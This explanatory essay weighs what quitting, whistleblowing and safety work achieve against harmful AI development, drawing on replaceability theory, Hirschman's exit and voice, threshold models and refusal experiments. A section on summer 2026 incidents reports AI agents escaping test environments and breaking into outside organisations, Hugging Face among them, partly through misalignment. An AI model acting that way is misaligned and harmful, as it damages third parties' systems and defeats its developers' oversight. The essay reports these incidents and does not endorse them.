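# Working against harmful AI development: what quitting, whistleblowing and safety work change

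## The choices open to an objector, and what counts as an effect

People who think an AI program is harmful can work against it from inside the company that runs it, from outside, or by refusing to take part. The decision is hardest for someone who already works there. A researcher at a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) might spend years improving those models and come to think that the program is dangerous. She may be wrong, but she has to decide what to do while she believes it. Whatever she chooses, somebody will tell her it is useless, either because the company will replace her if she resigns or because she will be helping the program she fears if she stays. Both arguments are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can bear on them.

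### What she can do

An objector's mildest option is to move within the company from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, to safety work, which includes research, testing, security and policy work meant to make harm less likely or less severe. She can also stay in her current job and object to her manager, the executives or the board. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that steers people towards work on AI risk, credits OpenAI employees with drawing clarifications and commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities. But 80,000 Hours encourages such efforts, and OpenAI might have clarified its position anyway. If objecting alone doesn't work, she can organise her colleagues. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees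 of frontier companies called for tools to slow automated AI development.

An objector can leave quietly, but outsiders will learn little from it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four people with senior ethics or safety roles, past or present, who had recently left OpenAI, but the list alone doesn't show which of them, if any, objected to anything. An objector can also leave with a public statement, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he had said.

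An objector can disclose what she knows to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, before or after she quits. People can disagree about where ordinary work ends and unauthorised disclosure begins. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny it and say their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. The dispute appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that Koch wrote with two others. They draw on their work helping AI whistleblowers, with whom they clearly sympathise.

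Outside the company she could test AI systems for an independent evaluator, join a government body, practise law, work as a journalist, campaign, or pay others to do this work. 80,000 Hours points to Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the report *AI 2027*. Journalists have exposed facts that companies had kept to themselves. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

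Someone who has a job offer but has not signed a contract has a simpler choice, because she can decline without giving up a job. The company may never learn why she declined.

Exit means leaving an organisation, or refusing to join it, because one objects to what it does. Voice means trying to change an organisation by objecting, from inside or after leaving. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, as a current or former insider, to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a newspaper. These can overlap. A public resignation is both exit and voice, so if the company then changes course, the cause may be the loss of the employee, her statement, or both. Hubinger and Marks used voice without exit, but they were responding to Coxon and might have kept quiet that week if he had stayed, so their example may not show that he could have done the same.

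### Harmful in what way

Researchers who call the same AI program harmful can mean different things. One may fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Another may object to weapons and surveillance, where the harm comes from a system doing exactly what the customer wants. A third may worry about people using the products now, such as someone in distress who gets bad advice from a chatbot.

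The best choice can depend on the objection. Safety work is an obvious choice for a researcher who fears loss of control, but it may do nothing for one who objects to surveillance, because a more controllable model can be a better surveillance tool. The researcher who objects to surveillance might do more by refusing the contract work or by telling a legislator what the system is for. A company can often remedy harm to its present users by itself, for example by changing the product, and an employee who wins that change has achieved much of what she wanted for those users. Someone who fears extinction has a harder task, because reform at one company does not reduce the danger from the others.

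Some people leave because they do not want to take part, whatever effect their leaving has. Evidence about effects cannot refute that reason, though they can use it to judge what else to expect from the decision.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Much of the argument in late 2026 depends on a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers.

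The best known began at OpenAI in July, when agents got out of the test environment during internal tests of its models' hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. They also hacked four other services, unnamed at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July, its discovery of the link with Hugging Face to 20 July, and its public admission to 21 July.

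Koch and his co-writers complain that OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had. They are right about the order, though if OpenAI's dates are correct, it spoke up a day after learning the cause. Their complaint is stronger for the incidents that came to light later. They write that OpenAI kept at least one of these quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not disclosed the later incidents as fast as it would have liked.

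A team inside OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. For anyone weighing an internal objection, the most telling point is that people in the company had relevant knowledge, but it did not reach those with the authority to act in a form they could use. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

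OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Starting on 23 July, its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. At first Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the test instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it counted two alignment problems among the causes. It later admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar,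 a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic for failing to detect the April break-in for roughly three months and for starting to look only after a rival's disclosure. Anthropic describes the review as proactive, but its own dates are consistent with the criticism.

Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their models in August and September. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

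OpenAI and Anthropic then paused parts of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed on 1 October. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off its next model's pre-training,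 the first and most expensive stage of training, until at least January.

### What counts as an effect

The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the act, and the fact that a change came after the act is weak evidence that the act caused it.

Public alarm, for example, is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's September pause, though the timing in one news report could easily suggest that it did. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that it paused because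 a research model gained limited internet access in September, and that it resumed 11 days after the pause began. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, some days before the public heard about the federal sites. OpenAI may already have known about those incidents, so they could still have influenced its decision.

Anthropic's transfer of roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work could mislead in the same way. The company described the transfer in its August post about the incidents, but it was part of a security drive that had started in April, months before anyone found the break-ins.

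Sometimes the evidence that one action caused another is much stronger. Anthropic says it reviewed its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. It began the review two days after that disclosure and had little to gain from crediting a competitor. Such clear evidence is rare for an individual employee, whose effect also depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she did not.

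Even a real effect may be far from what the objector wanted, so it helps to say whether it changed company conduct, rules or trajectory. Company conduct is what one company does, and OpenAI changed its conduct with the two-week halt it disclosed in August. Rules are what law and binding agreements require. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a US federal law that would make companies submit their models to government or licensed outside testers. Such a law would change the rules. The accord that OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in September did not change them, because it is voluntary. Trajectory is how fast AI develops, who develops it and how safely. It would change if, say, the most capable systems at every company arrived a year later than they otherwise would.

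A change in one company's conduct may not affect the trajectory. Rivals may carry on, and they may hire the people who left. The company may make up the lost time, or its pause may have been only partial. OpenAI notes that its first pause did not halt all research, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale work continues during Anthropic's delay and will offset part of it. Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after it announced the first pause. Anthropic distinguishes a company's decision to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it says needs coordination that outsiders can verify.

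Counting days of delay can also understate an effect. After OpenAI announced its first pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the point is for companies to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes. When the pause ended, OpenAI required automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the requirement lasts and other companies copy it, a two-week halt will have affected how safely the technology develops, even if the next model arrives on time.

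Evidence on what objectors achieve comes from five kinds of work, and most of it reaches company conduct more easily than trajectory.

| Kind of evidence | What it can help to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When one person's departure or objection should matter | The answer depends on quantities that few people have measured inside AI companies |
| Experiments and labour data | How workers respond to work they object to, and what a departure does to those left behind | The settings are often far from a frontier AI company |
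| Statistical studies of whistleblowing | What tends to change across many firms after a disclosure | Researchers miss the disclosures that never surfaced, and firms with whistleblowers may differ from the rest |
| Historical cases | The whole course of a dispute, sometimes over decades | People remember the dramatic cases, and history gives no second run without the objector |
| AI cases up to December 2026 | What happened at the companies in question | The cases are few and recent, several causes act at once, and the companies hold much of the information |

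## How much one person's departure should change in theory

When a researcher resigns because she thinks her company's AI program is dangerous, the company can try to hire a replacement. According to the replaceability argument, her resignation will therefore change very little. The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) asks which jobs an altruistic graduate should take, but the same reasoning applies to leaving one.

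MacAskill's example is Sophie, who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine. In that case, Sophie taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes the climate worse only if she causes more emissions than the engineer the company would otherwise have hired. She might cause fewer, since she cares about the climate and he assumes the typical petroleum engineer does not.

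### The premises

Applied to a researcher leaving an AI company, the argument needs four premises:

1. What counts is the difference between what happens if she leaves and what happens if she stays.
2. The company will fill her post.
3. The new person will do much the same work, about as well.
4. Her departure has no other effects worth counting.

The first premise is a moral one. The other three are factual, and they can fail.

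The second premise holds when qualified people are queuing for the job, but not when the employer cannot find them. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that admitted it struggled to find people who met its criteria. Joining such an employer adds close to one person to its staff, so leaving should reduce the staff by close to one.

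The third premise depends on a number that nobody in this debate has measured. MacAskill supposes that Sophie's replacement would do 90 percent as much good as she would, but in his later calculation of the case for earning money and donating it, he assumes that only half of the good would happen without her. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than his example. 80,000 Hours backed away from the simple version in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It advised that a person who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable, and that nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis.

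The replacement also leaves a job, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. If an AI company replaces the objector with a researcher from a rival, the company may lose almost nothing while the rival loses a researcher. If the replacement was doing safety work at a university, the objector's departure has reduced the amount of safety work in the world. Comparing the objector only with her replacement leaves out both effects.

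When an objector leaves, the fourth premise is the weakest. She may say publicly why she left or do useful work elsewhere, and the company loses her side of its internal arguments. Even if she says nothing, replacing her can affect the program in opposite ways. If she is unusually skilled, her replacement will advance it more slowly, which is what she wants, but if she is unusually careful, her replacement may take risks she would have refused, making the program more dangerous. Many objectors are probably both, so it is unclear whether their leaving helps or harms, and by how much.

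### What happens in the labour market

Economists can state the second premise more exactly by asking how many fewer people end up doing a kind of work when one person withdraws from it altogether.

The answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when pay rises by 1 percent, written here as a positive number. When one worker withdraws, employers have to offer slightly more to attract others. Higher pay draws some people in, and it also persuades employers to do without some posts. Pay stops rising when the new entrants and the abandoned posts together make up for the one person who left. The abandoned posts are the lasting fall in employment:

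fall in employment = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

In a field of 1,000 workers with e_d = 1 and e_s = 3, one departure raises pay by 0.025 percent. The higher pay attracts 0.75 of a worker (3 × 0.025 percent of 1,000) and leads employers to cut 0.25 of a post (1 × 0.025 percent of 1,000), so the field shrinks by 0.25 of a worker.

The estimated effect of one withdrawal is an average, so it can be a fraction of a researcher. Most companies will not change their plans over one resignation, but some company may be close enough to cutting a post that one more would make it do so. If 1,000 withdrawals would shrink the field by 250 people, each has an expected effect of a quarter of a person, even if most have no effect.

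80,000 Hours analyses the reverse case, a person joining an occupation, and finds that the effect varies widely between occupations. If labour supply and demand are equally elastic, one person joining adds half a job. Banking and consultancy probably give less than half, because their workers can easily move into other industries. Charity work probably gives more, because people who want to do it will accept lower pay. Where a few employers dominate, as in frontier AI, the effect should be slightly larger than the simple formula implies. It is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical schools, because another candidate takes the place of anyone who doesn't apply. Qualified doctors are in something more like an ordinary market, so one doctor's departure can reduce the number of doctors even though her decision not to apply to medical school would not have. Similarly,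 declining an AI company's offer as a graduate may matter less than resigning from the company five years later.

Applying the formula to AI researchers is mostly guesswork. 80,000 Hours found few estimates for particular industries. One study put the elasticity of supply of teachers to a single Norwegian school at 1.4, which with e_d = 1 would give a fall of 0.42, but estimates for hospital nurses varied widely. More recent work gives little reason to borrow figures from other jobs. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, model the labour market with a different supply response for each occupation, and find that these differences explain much of how employment in German occupations has changed.

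The result also depends on where the researcher goes. If she moves from one frontier company to another, she has not left the field, so the formula does not apply to the field. Her old company is one of several employers. If it can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate, its e_s is very large and its lasting loss is close to zero. When a researcher does leave the field, her company can therefore replace her fully while the field shrinks a little, because another employer further down the chain of hires does not replace the person it loses.

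Even a measured fall in employment would not show how much the technology had slowed. If a company can replace researchers with computing power or its own AI systems, e_d is high, so more posts disappear when people withdraw, but each lost post slows progress less.

If many people refuse a kind of work, the formula implies that pay for it should rise, even if the number of people employed hardly changes. MacAskill likewise argues that morally controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them. A pay premium for objectionable work would be evidence that refusals cost employers money.

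### A company of 1,000 researchers

The labour-market formula leaves out how long it takes to hire a replacement and how good the replacement is. In an invented example that includes both, one of a company's 1,000 researchers resigns. Her post is vacant for three months, and her replacement is 95 percent as productive as she was.

She would have done 3 person-years of work over three years. The company loses 0.25 of a person-year while the post is empty and another 0.14 because the replacement is slightly less productive for the remaining 2.75 years. The total, about 0.39 person-years, is 13 percent of what she would have contributed and 0.013 percent of the company's research labour. If progress depended on research labour alone, her departure would delay the company by about three and a half hours.

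A rare specialist's departure could matter much more. Suppose her post is empty for a year and her replacement is only 60 percent as productive. The company loses 1.8 person-years directly. If 50 colleagues also depend on her and work 10 percent more slowly while the post is empty, it loses another 5.

If 100 ordinary researchers left together, the company would probably run short of good candidates and fill the vacancies more slowly and less well than it would fill one. Multiplying the first result by 100 would therefore probably understate the effect. The last row of the table assumes that the posts stay empty for nine months on average and that the replacements are 85 percent as productive.

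| Who leaves (all figures invented) | Time vacant | Replacement's productivity | Person-years lost over three years | Share of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary researcher | 3 months | 95% | 0.39 | 0.013% |
| One rare specialist, with 50 colleagues slowed for a year | 12 months | 60% | 6.8 | 0.23% |
| 100 researchers, each as easy to replace as one | 3 months | 95% | 39 | 1.3% |
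| 100 researchers who are harder to replace together | 9 months | 85% | 109 | 3.6% |

The last case is equivalent to losing about 40 days of work by the entire research staff, which is a real delay for one company. The field would be delayed much less if the 100 people joined competitors, and perhaps hardly at all if they took the company's methods with them.

If these assumptions are roughly right, a single ordinary resignation should not visibly change a company's releases. Effects on research speed should be more likely where the people who left had scarce skills, worked in small teams or left in large numbers. If ordinary departures from large companies regularly led to long delays, either the replaceability argument would be wrong about AI researchers or the departures would be causing delays through something other than lost labour.

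### Leaving, objecting and loyalty

Objecting is one such route. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how firms, parties and states find out that they are getting worse, and what makes them recover. Customers and members can leave, which hurts the organisation but doesn't show what is wrong. They can also complain, which identifies the problem but takes more effort and may be easier to ignore.

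The possibility of leaving makes complaints harder to ignore. A manager who hears an objection from someone who may resign has to weigh the loss from giving way against the loss from her departure, multiplied by the chance that she will go. In the invented company, a 50 percent chance of losing one ordinary researcher is an expected loss of about 0.19 person-years, or ten weeks of one person's work. No sensible manager would postpone a major model just to avoid losing that much labour. But if 100 people make the same threat, and the manager again sees a 50 percent chance that they mean it, the expected loss is about 54 person-years. OpenAI's staff used a threat of this kind in 2023. Replaceability weakens internal objections as well as resignations, because an employer has little reason to fear losing someone it can easily replace.

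People who leave can no longer object from inside, and Hirschman thought that those who leave first are often those who would have objected most. He began with the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to the roads, so the railway lost its most troublesome critics. Because it could fall back on public money, the lost revenue put little pressure on it to improve.

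An AI company with plenty of applicants and investors could be in a similar position. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 researchers will speak up about safety and 30 of them resign in protest. The company loses 3 percent of its researchers and 60 percent of its internal critics. If it replaces them with people who don't share their worries, its later decisions could be worse than if all 50 had stayed. The change in who takes part in decisions may last for years, even though the loss of research labour is temporary.

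Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It gives them time to complain and a reason to try. It can also make their threats to leave more serious, since a manager learns more from a devoted employee who is about to resign than from one who changes jobs every year. But it can also keep people in place long after their objections have stopped having any effect. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their superiors came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could discount. As the policy got worse, these officials could more easily persuade themselves that they were needed to prevent something even worse.

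MacAskill sees a similar risk for people who take controversial jobs for altruistic reasons. They may burn out or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests they join a community of like-minded people and announce their intentions publicly, so that going back on them would be embarrassing. An employee who stays in order to object could similarly write down in advance what would make her leave.

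Hirschman also saw that an organisation can still harm people after they leave it. A railway customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from bad trains, but a researcher who fears that AI will escape human control remains exposed to whatever her old company builds. She therefore has a reason to care about the company after she leaves. Hirschman thought that such a person might stay longer than an ordinary dissatisfied member, or resign in protest and fight from outside.

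Making it easier to leave does not necessarily make leaders more responsive. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article written after the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all, because people with no way out have to organise and tell their leaders what has gone wrong. It argues that leaders are less responsive when leaving is possible but difficult. AI researchers may well be in that position. Many could find another job within weeks, but they might have to give up valuable shares to do it, so a few of the most determined might leave while the rest stay without organising.

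If Hirschman's theory is right, objections should succeed more often when the objectors could plausibly leave and would be hard to replace. Companies should also hear less internal criticism after a wave of protest resignations than before it. If companies instead became more cautious after their critics left, the signal sent by the departures must have mattered more than the loss of the people.

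### When one departure leads to others

A resignation can also affect what colleagues do next. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled people choosing between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, when what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will.

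Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to resign, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must resign before they will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the first resignation triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and so on until all 100 have left. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would resign and nobody would follow. The first resignation can therefore lead to 99 more or to none in two groups with almost identical opinions.

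Inferring what people think from what they do is therefore risky. A lone resignation may mean that the person's colleagues are content, or that dozens of them were each waiting for one more person to quit. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe an extreme case in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody is willing to be first, so nothing happens even though the whole group wants the same thing. They also found that outcomes become more predictable when individuals behave a little randomly. If people occasionally act before reaching their thresholds, a small gap between thresholds need not stop the process, so Granovetter's fragile example probably overstates how often a tiny difference between people would decide the outcome in a real company.

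Even a small chance that one resignation prompts many others can outweigh the direct loss of one researcher. If a resignation from the invented company has a 1 percent chance of leading 100 colleagues to leave together, the expected loss from their departures is about 1.09 person-years of labour, nearly three times the 0.39 from her own. The 1 percent is also invented, and it might be far too high for someone who resigns quietly, since her colleagues would not know about her objection.

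The simple model omits a drawback of failed attempts. The person with a threshold of 0 is the most willing to act first. If she leaves and nobody follows, the company has lost the person most likely to start the next protest. An objector who thinks her colleagues are close to acting might do better to find out privately how many would join her before she leaves.

If thresholds matter, most resignations should be followed by no others, and a few by many. Clusters alone would not prove that thresholds matter, because five people who resign in the same month may all be reacting to the same scandal or may have been waiting for the same bonus. Better evidence would be people saying they would have stayed if a particular colleague had, or departures spreading between people who worked together.

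### Reasons that do not depend on effects

So far the question has been what a departure brings about. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams disagreed about whether anything besides an act's consequences should count. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Williams attacked it, partly with the story of a chemist called George.

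George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife's job is straining the family, and their small children are suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the job will otherwise go to another candidate who would pursue it with more zeal. If George accepted, his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Utilitarianism therefore seems to imply that he should take the job.

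Williams thought this answer missed something, for two connected reasons. The first concerns negative responsibility, his term for the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George accepts that idea, he is as responsible for his rival's zeal as if it were his own. The second concerns integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and the utilitarian expects him to drop it as soon as someone else's plans change the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values in this way.

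Williams accepted that consequences can matter. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but objected that the utilitarian finds the question too easy.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has several replies, one of which is that George could do good by doing his job badly. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for staying. But Schindler is a limited model for an AI researcher, because an employee who works slowly on purpose may soon lose her job, and one who works well enough to keep it may speed up the program.

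A consequentialist can also count effects that the older chemist left out. George might be miserable in the laboratory and do his family no good, or his refusal might encourage other chemists to refuse. Williams doubted that such remote effects were enough to defend the theory. If accepting the job is right, a utilitarian must think George's misery rests on a mistake, and it is odd to let a mistaken feeling decide the matter. His refusal also can't encourage other chemists if they never hear about it.

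On integrity, MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but says that many people considering a controversial job are in a different position, either because they have no deep commitment against it or because their commitment is mistaken. Friedrich Engels hated working in his family's capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks that showed more integrity than refusing would have. This reply applies less well to an AI researcher who already opposes her company's program, because she is more like George. She would have to ask whether she objects to taking part in the work or only to its results. If she objects only to the results, staying might serve her purpose, as working at the firm served Engels'.

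MacAskill also thinks there are limits to what replaceability can excuse. He does not defend taking what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, even for a good cause. He puts jobs in petrochemicals and the arms industry in a less serious category, controversial careers. Someone who works in AI and believes it might kill everybody could reasonably wonder which category her job belongs in.

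A person might refuse to take part in a wrong to avoid being complicit, even if her contribution makes no difference. To be complicit is to take part knowingly in a wrong that others commit. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at once, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his bullet. If responsibility depended only on the difference each one made, nobody would be responsible for the death. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's theory, lists an end to complicity among the benefits of leaving.

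The consequentialist can answer that the soldiers acted wrongly as a group, because together they made a difference, but that one soldier who refuses still does not save the prisoner and should use his influence where it will save someone. This is a serious answer, and it shifts the dispute to whether one should count the harm a group does together or the harm each member adds. A reply to MacAskill on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a commentator named Allen, who claims to have spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Allen thinks that everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry together could not repay the harm they did with all the money they ever earned. MacAskill would ask instead how much harm one trader added beyond what her replacement would have done.

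Both calculations can be correct. In the invented company, one researcher leaving by herself reduces the research labour by 0.013 percent, and 1,000 times that is only 13 percent. But if all 1,000 researchers left together, the research would stop. Adding up the individual losses misses most of the program's work, so each researcher can be right that her leaving would change little, even though the program's harm depends entirely on people like her. A consequentialist will see this as a reason to organise, and to leave by herself only if that helps. Someone concerned about complicity will see it as a reason to leave whether or not anyone else does.

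People who refuse because of Williams's objection or the argument from complicity would probably keep refusing after learning that someone else will do the work, and experimenters have been able to test this. Neither argument predicts that a refusal will slow the program.

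## What experiments and labour data show about leaving and refusing

Economists have tested whether people still refuse to do something when they know refusing will change nothing. They offer volunteers money to do something most people would call wrong, and vary how much harm a refusal can prevent. Some people refuse even when refusing prevents no harm, but most take the money.

### When one refusal saves nobody

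Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of a healthy young mouse. The participants first watched a video of the procedure. Of the 124 who decided alone, each about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, all at the same time. Each of them could also take €10 or refuse, but if even one person in the group took the money, all eight mice died. A refusal could therefore save the mice only if the other seven people refused too. In the groups 58.6 percent took the money, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this afterwards.)

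The difference of 12.6 percentage points is barely statistically significant, so the mouse experiment would be weak evidence by itself. But the result held up in a second experiment with a different choice. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and in the groups a single selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) also had some groups choose one after another and told each person what the people before her had chosen.

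| Choice | How people decided | Participants | Took the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% |
| Mice | In groups of eight, all at once | 128 | 58.6% |
| Charity | Alone | 121 | 39.7% |
| Charity | In groups of eight, all at once | 120 | 58.3% |
| Charity | In groups of eight, one after another | 240 | 72.1% |

After choosing, people in the mouse groups estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. Half put it at 10 percent or less. Given how many people actually refused, the chance was about 0.2 percent, so most participants overestimated their influence. Those who thought they had more influence were more likely to refuse. Seventeen people guessed that nobody else in their group had taken the money, and only one of those 17 took it.

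These guesses may partly be excuses. Someone who has just taken €10 would like to believe that she could not have saved the mice anyway, and someone who has refused may assume that other people are like her. Falk and Szech asked 87 people with no stake in the charity experiment to predict its results, and their guesses were close to the participants'. That makes widespread self-deception less likely, though it doesn't prove that any one person's guess caused her choice. The comparison between people deciding alone and people in groups is better evidence because it doesn't rely on what participants said they believed.

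The comparison may understate how much influence matters, since people in groups were deciding about eight mice and people alone about one. Falk and colleagues estimate that if each person had decided alone about eight mice, only 8.9 percent would have taken the money. They assume that how much people care about the mice is unrelated to how much influence they think they have. This is doubtful, because the people who care most may also be the most likely to expect others to refuse the money.

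About 18 percent of those who were certain that they could not save the mice still refused, giving up €10. Payments came in sealed envelopes, so they were not refusing to impress anyone in the room. A few may have misunderstood the rules, and Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.6 percent of people would refuse regardless of the effect. The arguments from integrity and complicity describe this minority.

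People in groups became more selfish with experience. In the charity experiment, participants learned whether their group's donation had survived and then unexpectedly had to choose again. The share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose all at once and by 14.2 points in groups that chose in turn, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. When people chose in turn, hardly anyone refused the money after learning that someone before them had taken it. People who went first behaved much like those who decided alone, even though any of the seven after them could cancel the donation.

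If employees of an AI company learn in the same way, those who have watched several colleagues resign without effect may be harder to persuade to refuse than newcomers. But in the model that Falk and colleagues use, each person has more reason to refuse when she expects others to refuse, because her own refusal is then more likely to make a difference. An objector who can get her colleagues to make credible promises to refuse therefore gives each of them more reason to do so.

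In the experiments, one participant's refusal saved no mice unless everyone else refused too. Resigning from an AI company usually removes at least a little work, so someone who cares about results has slightly more reason to resign than a participant had to refuse.

### Whether disapproval weakens the excuse

People use the same argument outside the laboratory. Falk and colleagues recall that in 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British cabinet minister, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would gladly do so with fewer scruples. They also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him.

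Fastow's view suggests that people might stop using the excuse if those around them clearly thought the act was wrong. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested this in a series of experiments. The 2017 version of the paper reported that participants did not use the excuse when there was a social norm that the selfish act was immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

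Other experiments fit the weaker claim better. Most people would presumably disapprove of taking €10 at the expense of children with cancer, yet participants did it more often when their refusal was unlikely to matter. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2022) compared markets in which each trader could make only one harmful trade with markets in which traders could make several, so that others could step in if one held back. In the second kind, moral restraint disappeared. Participants still agreed that such trading was wrong, but traded mainly because they expected others to do so in their place.

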